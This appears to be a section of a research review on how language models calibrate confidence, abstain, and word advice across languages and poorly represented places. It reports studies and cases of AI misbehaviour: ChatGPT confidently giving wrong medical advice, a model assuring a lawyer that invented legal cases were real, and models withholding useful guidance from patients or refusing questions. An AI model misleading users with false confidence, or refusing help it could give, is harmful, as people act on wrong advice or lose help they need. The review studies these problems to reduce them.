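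In *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026), developers who serve small farmers in poorer countries describe their ability to evaluate accuracy as "only emerging" and warn that wrong advice can do farmers substantial material harm.

### What a single case can establish

The donated histories document individual errors more reliably than the case of the accountants who corrected American tax guidance for Canadian clients, because the researchers had the conversations themselves and not later accounts of them. In one conversation, ChatGPT advised against tuberculosis screening for an infant who had been exposed to the active disease, contrary to guidelines. In another, it suggested diet and exercise to someone whose blood test showed severe anaemia that needed urgent care. A third user, who had no training, got a recommendation for the highly toxic weedkiller paraquat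 with no warning about protective equipment.

A case like this proves that the failure can happen in real use. A surviving transcript also shows whether the reply hedged at all, which a test score usually doesn't. A single case can't show how often the failure happens or whether it also affects people in well-documented countries. It also doesn't establish harm unless someone learns what the user did next, since the parent may have had the infant screened anyway.

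Reports of travellers who set out for invented places would need the same care. The non-existent market in Guntur, from the stories in *TALES*, shows that a model can invent a destination. If a traveller went looking for it, that would be evidence that someone believed the model, but an investigator would still need the original chat, the name and date of the model, and proof that the place wasn't a misspelling or an old name. Cases also reach the press because they are striking, so a wrong bus fare or a slightly wrong notice period goes unreported, though errors of that size may be far more common.

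A well-documented case is most useful as the starting point for a test. Researchers could give current models the infant's case many times in two versions, one set in Pakistan and one in a country with more medical text online, and have local clinicians grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

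## Trials of methods that correct confidence or withhold answers

If a model is overconfident in Hausa, a developer can recalibrate its confidence scores or have it withhold its least certain answers. Withholding works only if the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Recalibration doesn't change how the answers are ranked, so it barely changed the small share of questions answered in African languages, which Grimbly measured at 7.6%. Researchers have therefore looked for better confidence signals inside the model, in extra replies, and in prompts that change how the model reasons.

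Developers can also intervene during training. Label smoothing, which Huang and colleagues tested, needs no examples in the poorly represented languages. Yang et al. (2026) found in *On Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* that adding a small set of cheaply translated examples during tuning or recalibration improved calibration in languages other than English, though they worked with older models such as Llama 2.

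### Confidence from intermediate layers

*Beyond the Final Layer* measured calibration in eight families of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using exam questions in 15 languages and reading questions in 122 language varieties, all translated by people. On the exam questions, Llama 3 had an expected calibration error of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in the other languages. Seven of the eight families were better calibrated in English, and the exception, Olmo 3, was badly calibrated in English too.

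Aya, Cohere's family of multilingual models, was overconfident in every language, with average confidence of 77% and accuracy of 49%. Llama 3 was well calibrated in English but mostly underconfident in other languages.

| Language | Accuracy, Llama 3 | ECE, Llama 3 | AUROC, Llama 3 | Accuracy, Aya | ECE, Aya | AUROC, Aya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 0.046 | 0.804 | 57.4% | 0.207 | 0.747 |
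| Spanish | 52.0% | 0.182 | 0.717 | 51.1% | 0.282 | 0.711 |
| Bengali | 35.2% | 0.249 | 0.584 | 31.3% | 0.290 | 0.600 |
| Swahili | 32.2% | 0.238 | 0.611 | 31.3% | 0.320 | 0.582 |
| Yoruba | 27.4% | 0.082 | 0.580 | 26.4% | 0.301 | 0.607 |

Llama 3's expected calibration error (ECE) differed mainly between English and other languages. It averaged 0.230 for languages with little training text and 0.217 for those with plenty. Ranking quality varied more with the amount of training text, at 0.611 for languages with little and 0.674 for those with plenty.

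Llama 3's underconfidence seems to conflict with Grimbly's results, in which token probabilities were far too high in African languages, but a difference in method may explain this. Grimbly rescaled the probabilities of the four answer letters to add up to one, so the chosen letter always got at least 25%. *Beyond the Final Layer* uses the letter's probability among all the tokens the model could write, so any probability given to a space or a stray word lowers the confidence. In Arabic, Llama 3 was right 38% of the time with an ECE of 0.331. If underconfidence alone produced that error, average confidence was about 5%, which would be impossible with rescaling. The figure therefore doesn't mean that Llama 3's written answers in Arabic would sound hesitant.

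The proposed correction relies on the models' layered structure. Both models process text through a stack of 32 layers, and normally only the last one supplies token probabilities. The researchers applied the last layer's probability calculation to every layer and recorded how much probability each gave to the answer the model eventually chose. In English, calibration kept improving up to the last layer. In nearly all other languages, it was best some layers earlier and then got worse. The researchers suspect that English-centred training distorts the last layers, but they inferred this from the pattern and didn't retrain a model to check.

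Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble (LACE) uses a set of marked questions in each language to find the layers with a lower ECE than the last layer. It averages the probabilities from those layers and can then apply an ordinary recalibration. The model's answer stays the same. The table gives averages over the 15 languages of the exam test.

| Source of confidence | ECE, Llama 3 | AUROC, Llama 3 | ECE, Aya | AUROC, Aya |
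|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.224 | 0.641 | 0.244 | 0.683 |
| Better layers, same set for all languages | 0.118 | 0.739 | 0.131 | 0.686 |
| LACE | 0.060 | 0.729 | 0.114 | 0.684 |
| LACE plus recalibration | 0.031 | 0.691 | 0.035 | 0.671 |

The rise in Llama 3's AUROC is the most useful result because these layers reordered the answers, which recalibration cannot do. Llama 3.1 70B's AUROC rose even more, from 0.652 to 0.794. Aya's ranking did not change, so for Aya the method mainly made the confidence scores more realistic.

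Some of the fall in ECE probably comes from fitting each language separately. The standard corrections in the comparison used one fit for all languages, whereas Grimbly fitted each language on its own and reached an ECE of about 0.05 without involving the inner layers.

The gains also shrank outside multiple-choice tests. On open factual questions, LACE lowered Llama 3's ECE in languages other than English only from 0.257 to 0.211. On mathematics problems, it roughly halved ECE in those languages, from 0.384 to 0.193, but raised it in English from 0.148 to 0.181. LACE also needs access to the model's internals and marked questions in every language, which are hardest to find for languages with the least text.

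A signal learned in one language might remove the need for marked questions in others. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) used only French questions to train a probe, a simple formula that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. They then used it in five other languages. With Qwen3 8B on open questions, its AUROC was 0.82 in French and Spanish, 0.73 in Polish and 0.70 in English. Probes generally separated right answers from wrong ones less well in languages less similar to the training language, and the researchers attribute some of the calibration errors to the model's lower accuracy in the new language. All six languages in the trial have plenty of text, whereas a probe carried from French to Yoruba would face both a less similar language and lower accuracy. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) found that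 such signals differ between languages in a regular, linear way, and used this pattern to transfer them, without further training, to languages with less text.

### Feedback in related languages

People who can't see inside a model can check its answers by asking it for more replies. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) had a model answer a question, then write three paragraphs, each in a different related language, on whether the answer was correct. The model then read the paragraphs and judged whether the answer was true or false, and the system abstained if the model judged it false. Each question took five replies instead of one.

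They chose the related languages by comparing features such as grammar, sound and geography. Their tests used machine translations of English questions. The seven poorly represented languages were all South Asian, including Bengali, Tamil and Nepali. A decision counted as correct if the model kept a right answer or withheld a wrong one. The table shows GPT-4's results on exam questions.

| Language of the feedback | Correct decisions, 8 well-represented languages | Correct decisions, 7 thinly represented languages |
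|---|---|---|
| Same as the question | 72.8% | 61.3% |
| English | 78.9% | 61.7% |
| Three random languages | 69.8% | 63.1% |
| Three related languages | 78.5% | 67.8% |

Using related languages helped where text was scarce, but a gap of almost 11 points remained. On a test of everyday common sense, the method beat the best earlier method by less than two points in the poorly represented languages. It worked best when the paragraphs disagreed with one another, because the disagreement prompted the model to reconsider.

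In the same trial, Feng and colleagues tested a method that takes much less computation, asking the model to state its confidence. Aya-13B gave useful figures in well-represented languages, but in the others it repeated one figure, such as 0.8, for almost every question, so its stated confidence was no guide to which answers to trust.

Correct decisions are an incomplete measure of success, because a model that can answer only 35% of questions correctly would score 65% by declining them all. Aya-13B's best average in the thinly represented languages was 63.5%. Feng and colleagues also found that related-language feedback spread correct decisions more evenly between languages. Its Gini coefficient, which is zero when all languages score the same, was 0.028, compared with 0.032 for the most even older method. But a language whose speakers received only justified refusals would look well served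 on this measure too.

Later methods changed how the model uses the extra replies. Some of the feedback is wrong and can lead a model to a bad decision, so *CausalAbstain* (2025) estimates how much the feedback affects the decision about the answer and uses only feedback that seems to improve it. *MKA* (2025) translates the question into several languages instead of using feedback. It picks the answer most like the others, calculates confidence from how similar the answers are in meaning, and abstains when confidence is below a cut-off. As in the tests of repeated legal questions, agreement is only a weak guarantee that an answer is correct, and the training text in the different languages may have the same gaps.

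### Reasoning in English

A simpler approach changes only the prompt. Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning*, compared nine methods for estimating a model's uncertainty on multiple-choice questions in 22 languages. They left each question in its original language but told the model to reason in English. This substantially improved the estimates in poorly represented languages and closed the gap with well-represented ones. They conclude that the models largely understand these languages, and that the estimates become unreliable when the models have to write in them.

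Token probabilities worked better in smaller models, and stated confidence worked better in larger ones. This is consistent with Grimbly's results, where stated confidence was usually a worse signal than token probability in African languages but did no worse in Qwen2.5 32B, one of the two largest models tested.

However, models sometimes misunderstand the question. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) describes a model whose written reasoning expressed doubt about the wording of a mathematics problem in Swahili and went through several interpretations. Its final reply confidently gave a wrong solution without mentioning this doubt. A developer could use such reasoning as a warning signal, but users who see only the reply get no warning.

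*Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) found that translating more of the prompt into English corrected more misunderstandings but sometimes made correct answers wrong, especially in languages with little text. The benefit also varied by model. With English prompts, Qwen became considerably more accurate in less-represented languages, and its calibration often improved.

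### One cut-off for 51 languages

A service that uses a model's confidence scores needs a cut-off below which it withholds the answer or passes the question to a person. Yao and colleagues found that, with a cut-off of 0.9, three commercial decision models handled far more voice-assistant requests in English than in other languages. Translating the requests into English beforehand removed most of the difference.

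| Decision model | English | Swahili | Swahili, translated | Javanese | Javanese, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gpt-6-luna | 59% | 36% | 58% | 27% | 57% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 75% | 41% | 72% | 47% | 73% |
| Perplexity Decider | 78% | 48% | 76% | 55% | 76% |

Many of the requests passed to a person did not need one. The share that a model gets right but does not handle is

correct but passed on = accuracy − share handled × (1 − error rate among those handled)

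For gpt-6-luna, this is 22% of all requests in English (0.78 − 0.59 × 0.949) and 32% in Swahili. An ordinary calibration check would have missed the problem, because the model's ECE did not differ detectably from its English value in any other language.

Setting a separate cut-off for each language requires labelled examples, and it still left English 17 to 19 percentage points ahead in the share of requests handled, or 7 to 14 points ahead after translation. On new requests, about half the cut-offs missed their target error rate of 5%.

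They also tried a stricter procedure that accepts a cut-off only if it can guarantee, with 90% confidence, an error rate of at most 5%. With 83 marked examples per language, it almost never found one. With 300, it found one in 63% of trials for Microsoft's model, 55% for Perplexity's and 11% for OpenAI's. When it found none, the service would have had to pass on every request.

An older type of classifier, trained on examples in all 51 languages, had a gap of 1.8 points on requests it understood in both versions, compared with 8.6 to 11.7 for the commercial models. Its service was more equal but also less reliable, since in its worst language it got 13.9% of the requests it handled wrong, compared with at most 8.2% for the commercial models.

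### Sending uncertain questions to a larger model

Some services save money by giving every question to a small model first and passing on to a larger model only the questions it answers least confidently. Low confidence then gets the user a better model instead of a refusal. This puts users at a disadvantage in languages where the small model is wrongly confident, because their questions are less likely to reach the larger model.

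In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) simulated this arrangement with three families of open models in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. When they ranked questions in all four languages together, the share sent to the larger model differed between languages by up to 30 percentage points. The larger models were 26 to 33 points more accurate on a reading test, so unequal access could greatly affect the accuracy of answers in each language. Giving each language the same quota removed the difference in access and reduced overall accuracy only slightly.

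Equal quotas for sending each language's questions to a larger model don't make the small models' confidence a better guide to their errors. On a harder test of knowledge and reasoning, the small models were often confident and wrong, so low confidence was barely better than chance at identifying the errors that the larger model would correct (AUROC 0.51). With equal quotas, the larger model would still receive a more or less random selection of questions in each language.

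### When abstention widens a gap

Abstention can also widen gaps in accuracy. Grimbly and Yao and colleagues both cite 2021 work by Jones and colleagues that demonstrated this. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 English questions right and 50 of 100 Hausa ones, a gap of 30 points. If it withholds answers below a confidence cut-off, it might answer 70 of the English questions and get 66 right (94%), and answer 40 of the Hausa ones and get 22 right (55%). The gap grows to 39 points because the English confidence scores are much better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

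However, in Du and colleagues' tests of decision models, a shared cut-off narrowed the gap in accuracy between English and Tamil from about 8 points to 5. Tamil speakers would have received fewer but more accurate answers.

### Refusals about poorer countries

Refusals can also vary with the country a question is about. Hung (2026), in *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance*, asked Llama 3 8B in English for eight statistics about AI in each of 213 countries and territories, such as the number of patents in 2025. Of the 1,704 replies, 44% stated that the model lacked the data, 11% gave a figure, and most of the rest discussed the topic without giving one. Of the 30 places with the highest refusal rates, 10 were in Sub-Saharan Africa, 8 were in Latin America and the Caribbean, and none were in Western Europe or East Asia.

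Hung interprets this as a failure to recognise the technical capacity of poorer countries. But Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, so the model could not have known figures for 2025, and declining was the right response for every country. Hung did not check the figures the model gave, which were probably guesses. The model may therefore have invented more figures for richer countries without knowing more about them.

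The regional pattern is also weak. Sub-Saharan Africa has nearly 50 countries, so 10 of the 30 places is only somewhat more than its share. With eight questions per country, one or two replies can move a country far up or down the ranking. Angola is among both the places with the most refusals and the 20 with the most figures. The audit shows unequal refusal but can't show that people asking about poorer countries lost any correct information.

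### Harm prevented and help withheld

Withholding answers is most justified when a mistake is dangerous and the user can't detect it. Feng and colleagues recommend abstention because models know less in poorly represented languages and would otherwise invent answers. When ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for an exposed infant, the parent would have been better off with no answer and a referral to a clinic.

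One argument against withholding answers is that refusals can also disadvantage users. Yao and colleagues point out that speakers of languages with more deferred requests get less automation and may wait longer for a person. A health chatbot that answered only 7.6% of questions in African languages would make few mistakes but be of little use. If it answered every question asked in English, it would also add to the advantage English speakers already have.

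Much of the disagreement comes down to what happens to a person who gets no answer. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs *L* points and going without costs *d* points. The model should then answer when its chance of being right exceeds

(L − d) / (L + 1)

If *d* is zero, this gives the same cut-offs as the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. The numbers below are invented.

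| Situation | Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Cost of no answer (d) | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user can easily ask someone else | 3 | 0 | 75% |
| The user has nowhere else to ask | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| The user has nowhere else to ask, and nobody will catch a mistake | 7 | 1 | 75% |

A lack of other help, such as a nearby clinic, lowers the confidence cut-off for answering because withholding an answer does more harm, but it can also raise the cut-off because mistakes go uncorrected. Yao and colleagues measured how often systems deferred requests but not what happened to the people who made them. Without that evidence, a developer is guessing how much harm wrong answers and withheld answers do.

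A model that ranks its answers more accurately by confidence can withhold more wrong answers without withholding more right ones. Moving the cut-off alone reduces one of these errors at the expense of increasing the other. A service that withholds answers more often in some languages than in others should at least publish the share of questions it answers in each language, alongside its error rate.

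### Methods tested on languages but not on places

Nearly all of these trials varied the language of the questions but not the subject. LACE, the feedback method and the routing experiment used exam, reading or common-sense questions translated from English. The voice-assistant requests were about alarms, music and the time. These trials therefore provide evidence about how well the methods work for speakers of Tamil or Swahili, but not for questions about customs in Tamil Nadu or law in Tanzania.

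Several of the methods work by language, so they would not single out a question about a poorly represented place if it were in English. LACE chooses its layers by language and would treat an English question about a Malawian funeral like one about an American wedding. Separate cut-offs and equal quotas for each language have the same limitation. A prompt to reason in English would change little when the user already writes in English.

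Gains from English may also not carry over to cultural questions. *MultiNRC* (2025), a test of reasoning with questions written by native speakers, found that translation into English helped models with mathematics but made a negligible difference on average to cultural reasoning. The researchers suggest that the models had seldom encountered the cultural facts in any language. *MSQA* tested web search and repeated sampling on cultural facts, but it measured whether answers improved, not whether a model could tell which answers to withhold.

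*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) asks a model the same multiple-choice cultural question in several languages, takes the most common answer as correct, and trains the model to reject the others. The method aims for consistency across languages and neither corrects confidence nor withholds answers. It could make overconfidence worse when the model answers correctly only in the local language. DeepSeek V3, for example, handled the taarof scenes much better in Persian than in English. If it made the same mistake about a taxi fare in most other languages as in English, the method would treat that mistake as correct and train the model to give the wrong advice in Persian too.

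## Experiments with readers and ways of warning them

Even when a chatbot withholds some answers, people judge the rest largely by their wording. A model with well-calibrated confidence scores can still mislead users if its sentences sound more certain than its scores. Experiments with readers test how people respond to an assured tone, but nearly all use general knowledge or everyday tasks, so they don't measure how often that tone misleads people about places that models represent poorly, such as Malawi.

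### Strong wording on wrong answers

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested whether models word their wrong answers more cautiously than their right ones. They gave GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1 the same 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Because models rarely express confidence unless prompted, each prompt included ten worked examples, half expressing certainty and half expressing doubt. Paid raters sorted GPT-4o's phrases into weak, moderate and strong, and classifiers trained on those ratings sorted Llama's phrases.

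Across the five languages, 15.22% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. Strongly worded answers expressed absolute or nearly absolute certainty, with phrases such as "I am 100% sure it is", so a calibrated model would almost never have been wrong in them. The table compares each model's error rate on strongly worded answers with its error rate on all the questions.

| Language | GPT-4o, all answers | GPT-4o, strongly worded | Llama 3.1 70B, all answers | Llama 3.1 70B, strongly worded |
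|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19% | 11% | 33% | 36% |
| French | 24% | 16% | 42% | 43% |
| German | 22% | 15% | 66% | 66% |
| Japanese | 23% | 15% | 54% | 53% |

GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong somewhat less often than its other answers, so the wording gave readers a little information, while Llama's strong wording gave them none. The German figures for Llama are suspicious, however. The smaller Llama model scored 23% in German, below the 25% expected from guessing, although GPT-4o answered 78% of the same questions correctly. A problem with the answer format seems more likely than a complete lack of knowledge.

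The models' wording also followed each language's habits. GPT-4o used strong phrases in 42% of its English answers, 53% of its German ones and 80% of its Mandarin ones, while 59% of its Japanese phrases were weak. In Mandarin, 18% of the strongly worded answers were wrong. Strongly worded wrong answers therefore made up about 14% of all Mandarin answers (80% × 18%), compared with about 5% of English ones by the same calculation. The raters agreed only loosely on how strong a phrase was, and least of all in Mandarin, so small differences between languages mean little.

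### Which answers readers rely on

Rathi and colleagues then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three language pairs, English with French, German or Japanese. Each person saw 60 hard geography questions, such as one about the capital of Kiribati, half in English and half in the other language. With each question, they saw only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. Because the answer was hidden, people could respond only to the wording.

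| Language | Readers who relied on strong wording | GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

The last column is the chance that a reader relies on a strongly worded answer that is wrong. It is highest in Japanese, where people relied on replies with any kind of confidence phrase, including hedges, more than people did in English. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, but Japanese readers gave those hedges less weight.

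The ranking changes after accounting for how often the model uses strong wording. Readers would rely on strongly worded wrong answers in about 5 of every 100 GPT-4o answers in German, at most 5 in Japanese and about 3 in English. These estimates leave out hedged wrong answers that readers relied on anyway, which would add most to the Japanese total.

Rathi and colleagues report that people tend to rely on replies with no confidence phrase even more than on strongly worded ones. This may be the most important result for everyday use, because models normally leave such phrases out. A chatbot can therefore be overconfident about a taxi fare in Tehran without writing "certainly".

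All the languages in the study have plenty of text online. Participants lost nothing by relying on a wrong answer, and checking would have taken effort. Both conditions may have raised reliance in every language.

### What a hedge means to its reader

Even when a model hedges, readers may not understand its words as intended. Terranova and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write answers at several levels of certainty in seven languages, then asked up to ten native speakers of each language how sure the AI seemed. Each person gave a lowest and highest likely percentage for each answer.

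The two figures were typically 22 to 29 points apart, so even a single reader took a hedge to mean a range. Readers also differed in how they interpreted the same hedge. Some thought a Japanese answer meaning roughly "I really don't have confidence, but I'll go with B for now" expressed almost no confidence, while others thought it expressed low to moderate confidence.

Italian and Hindi speakers also gave higher percentages to the least certain phrases than most other groups, while Japanese speakers gave lower ones to the most certain phrases. But GPT-5 mini wrote the phrases separately in each language, so its Italian hedges may have been firmer. The attention checks could also have hidden some variation. They excluded anyone who gave a supposedly uncertain phrase a maximum above 60%, or a supposedly certain one a minimum below 40%, and three of the ten Hindi speakers failed them. Some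 of those excluded may have been careless, but others may have understood the phrases differently, which was the subject of the study.

The Japanese results appear to conflict with those of Rathi and colleagues, whose Japanese speakers relied more on confidently worded replies, but the two studies measured different things. People can notice that a reply sounds unsure and still rely on it, particularly if hedging is normal politeness in their language. Ratings of how confident an AI sounds therefore can't replace tests of whether people rely on its replies.

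Terranova and colleagues also compared four confidence signals in open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, token probability was the best calibrated, followed by agreement across samples, hedges and stated percentages. They scored each hedge using the percentages that people had given to similar phrases, so the score reflects what a reader would understand. Asking for a hedge made token probability less well calibrated, raising its average ECE from 0.11 when the model gave only a letter to 0.28 when it added a hedge.

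Real advice is closer to their test without answer options, where hedges instead did slightly better than token probability. Both did poorly, with an ECE of 0.490 for hedges and 0.537 for token probability. The confidence a reader would take from a hedge therefore differed from the model's accuracy by an average of about 49 percentage points, so developers can't fix the assured tone just by telling a model to express its uncertainty in words.

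### Hesitation without grounds

*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) distinguishes phrases that tie a claim to evidence or a degree of likelihood from "performed hesitancy", which sounds careful but does neither. For example, ending an essay by calling the matter an open question can be performed hesitancy if nothing in the essay shows why it is open.

Bakhshi compared 150 English essays by human experts and non-experts with 75 by four models from 2025 and early 2026. Performed hesitancy appeared about twice as often in the models' essays (0.114 times per sentence) as in those of either human group (0.057 and 0.058). A typical model essay contained about 12 instances and a typical human essay 5 or 6. The models used markers of genuine hesitancy less often than experts did but more often than non-experts.

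Bakhshi never checked which claims were true, so the study doesn't show that the models expressed hesitation about the false ones. A language model labelled the sentences, and its labels were not fully compared with human labels. Bakhshi's prompts also included an instruction to engage honestly with uncertainty, which the human writers never had. This may have produced some of the models' extra hesitation.

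The distinction is still useful for judging advice about places. A chatbot could tell the traveller in Tehran to accept the free taxi ride and add that "customs are complex and can vary". The remark is true, but it could be added to advice about any country, and the traveller still wouldn't know that the driver expects to be paid.

### One answer with three kinds of warning

In an invented example, a tenant in Sydney asks a chatbot, "How long does my landlord have to return my deposit?" without mentioning the city. The chatbot gives California's rule, but in New South Wales a government agency normally holds the deposit, and the tenant can claim it directly.

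| Version (illustration) | Answer | What the tenant can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | "Your landlord has 21 days to return your deposit or list the deductions." | Wait three weeks for a payment that may never come |
| Blanket disclaimer | The same sentence, then "This is general information, not legal advice, and may contain mistakes." | Check everything or nothing, with no clue to which part could be wrong |
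| Specific warning | "In California, your landlord has 21 days to return your deposit or list the deductions. I've assumed you live there. The rule differs by state and country, and in some places a public agency holds the deposit. Tell me where you live, or check your local government's tenancy website." | See at once that the answer is for the wrong place, then name the right one or look up the agency |

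A tenant in Los Angeles would see the same blanket disclaimer under a correct answer, so it can't help either tenant decide how much to trust the reply. With the specific warning, the Sydney tenant would know to look elsewhere, and the Los Angeles tenant would have a reason to continue.

The specific version states the scope of the answer, invites the user to supply the place, and names somewhere to check. There is separate evidence on each technique, but none of the experiments below tested all three together on questions about local rules.

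### Asking first

In their audit of assumed jurisdictions, Wang and Suresh recommend that assistants ask users which place they mean. This could prevent the tenant's mistake, but questions also affect how people treat the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing and installing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person then saw one correct answer and two that broke a requirement in the written brief, for example by proposing delivery in two weeks when the lock had to be installed within one.

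| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The questions made people more willing to accept any answer, but didn't make them better at telling good answers from bad ones. The gap in acceptance between good and bad answers was 22 points without questions and 24 with them. People accepted 60% of answers with a mistake in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, and 43% of answers with a mistake elsewhere. Someone who has just typed "Sydney" in reply to a question may therefore be especially unlikely to check whether the rule comes from Sydney.

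That is a cost of asking, but not necessarily a reason to avoid it. The questions in the experiment couldn't prevent the mistakes, because the researchers planted them regardless of what people answered. Asking for a country can prevent a wrong-country answer. If the same acceptance rates held, asking would reduce the number of wrong answers people accept as long as

wrong answers after asking < (0.39 / 0.52) × wrong answers before = 0.75 × wrong answers before

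So the question would need to remove more than a quarter of the wrong answers. That seems achievable when the model has information about the rules of both places and has picked the wrong one. It is much less certain when the model has little information about the user's country. In the antibiotic tests, models had the information that the patient was in Norway and still cited the right guideline only 8% of the time. In such cases, asking the question would make the answer feel tailored to the user without improving its content much.

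### Stating the scope of the answer

A reply that begins "In California" lets a reader in Sydney see that the rule applies somewhere else, even if they know no tenancy law. The model only has to state where its rule comes from, which doesn't require a reliable estimate of its own confidence. This is a considerable advantage for poorly represented places, where confidence signals are weakest.

Dates could work in the same way. Two-thirds of the traceable errors in Epstein's test of Australian medical rules were outdated Australian rules, so naming the country wouldn't have exposed them. With a phrase like "under the 2023 schedule", a doctor would at least know which version to check against the current one.

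None of the reader experiments here tested stating the scope, so it is still only a proposal. It can also fail. A model that has learned an American rule as if it were universal may not know to add "in California". Or it may attach the user's country to a rule from elsewhere, much as the models cited real New South Wales acts for things those acts don't say, and the wrong label would make the answer more convincing.

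### Marking the claim in doubt

The best evidence for specific hedges comes from a puzzle task in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026). A person describes a puzzle piece, and an AI that can see the pieces picks one. The researchers showed 210 people recordings of these exchanges and asked whether the AI had chosen the intended piece. They varied the AI's message but kept its choice in each recording the same.

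With the AI's ordinary messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong choices and couldn't tell them from right ones. When the message described the chosen piece precisely and added a hedge only where the choice was wrong, they accepted 36% of the wrong choices but still 74% of the right ones.

The researchers could put those hedges in the right places because they already knew which choices were wrong. In another version, they placed the hedges using the model's own uncertainty, which separated wrong choices from right ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC about 0.55). People deferred to these hedges without making better decisions, and Poelitz and colleagues warn that they can do more harm than good.

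In Grimbly's tests, stated confidence in African languages also had an AUROC of 0.55. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a chatbot that used this confidence to decide where to hedge would probably mark correct claims in Hausa nearly as often as wrong ones. Claim-by-claim hedges only work well when confidence is usually higher for correct claims than for wrong ones, so they are likely to work worst for speakers of poorly represented languages, who need them most.

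The precise description is easier to apply here. It told people what the AI had chosen, so they could compare that with what they had in mind. An answer about a local rule could similarly name the law, the place and the people it covers. A reader may then notice that an act on commercial leases is the wrong one for a flat, even if the model's answer expresses high confidence.

Other ways of marking doubt have had mixed results. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) studied people answering difficult questions with a model's help, and tested highlighting the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. It reports that highlighting reduced over-reliance, but slowed people down and was less effective than a persistent disclaimer at helping them accept good advice and reject bad advice.

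Contradictions can also warn readers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. The researchers suggest that software could find and highlight them. For local advice, it could compare several replies to the same question and show where they disagree, for example on a notice period. The tenant would not have to ask three times, but the software would miss any error that the model repeats in every reply.

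### Naming a source the user can check

Models often appeal to authority without giving people a way to check it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 real exchanges in English. Among replies containing a claim or recommendation that the user then engaged with, 31.9% invoked research, experts, reports or another outside authority, but only 1.33% included a web address. The exported records may have lost some source links, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

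Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of those replies. Expressions of uncertainty were weakly associated with users checking an answer rather than challenging it. These are observations of ordinary conversations, so they can't show that hedges caused the checking. They also miss people who looked something up elsewhere without mentioning it.

Giving users sources seems to help. Zheng and colleagues cite *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* for the finding that sources helped users reject more wrong answers, though they also made users less willing to ask follow-up questions. Those tests didn't concern places where good sources are scarce.

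A source is only useful if it supports the claim. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) discusses an evaluation of commercial legal research tools that gave false or badly supported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some answers cited a real case that didn't support the point. Checking that a case exists takes seconds, but reading it closely enough to see that it doesn't apply can take a lawyer much longer, and a newcomer may not be able to do it at all.

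The check also has to happen outside the conversation. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an American lawsuit that Karnatak and colleagues describe, lawyers filed fictitious cases that ChatGPT had written. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were.

For poorly represented places, naming an institution is probably safer than naming a section of a law, because a model is more likely to be right about whether a tenancy agency exists than about its rules. But a referral doesn't help someone who can't reach the service, such as a patient with no clinic nearby. Karnatak and colleagues also describe a medical test in which models gave fuller guidance to a person presented as a doctor than to a patient asking the same question. In one case, the psychiatrist got detailed instructions for reducing a dose, while the patient got only a generic referral.

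### Do people learn to ignore warnings?

One objection to these warnings is that people will soon stop reading them if they appear too often, for example if every answer about Nigeria ends with a reminder that customs vary.

The direct evidence is weak. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short passages about finance, health and AI, with a disclaimer in small type, in bold, in a banner at the top, or not at all. The position made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. Todkar attributes this partly to habituation, but the study didn't measure whether responses faded with repetition. The question about influence also seems unreliable, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.26 for the banner. At least one participant said a disclaimer had increased their confidence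 by making the AI seem aware of its limits.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, by contrast, a persistent disclaimer did more than the other methods to improve people's decisions about when to trust the model on questions from the American law school entrance test, and it didn't significantly slow them down. It was less successful on the study's second task. The experiment also doesn't show whether a disclaimer would still work after months of daily use.

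The Japanese results in Rathi and colleagues' experiment are consistent with the objection, because people gave hedges less weight in a language where hedging is routine. But Japanese speakers learned those conventions from one another over a lifetime, so the study can't show that English speakers would pick up the same habit from a chatbot.

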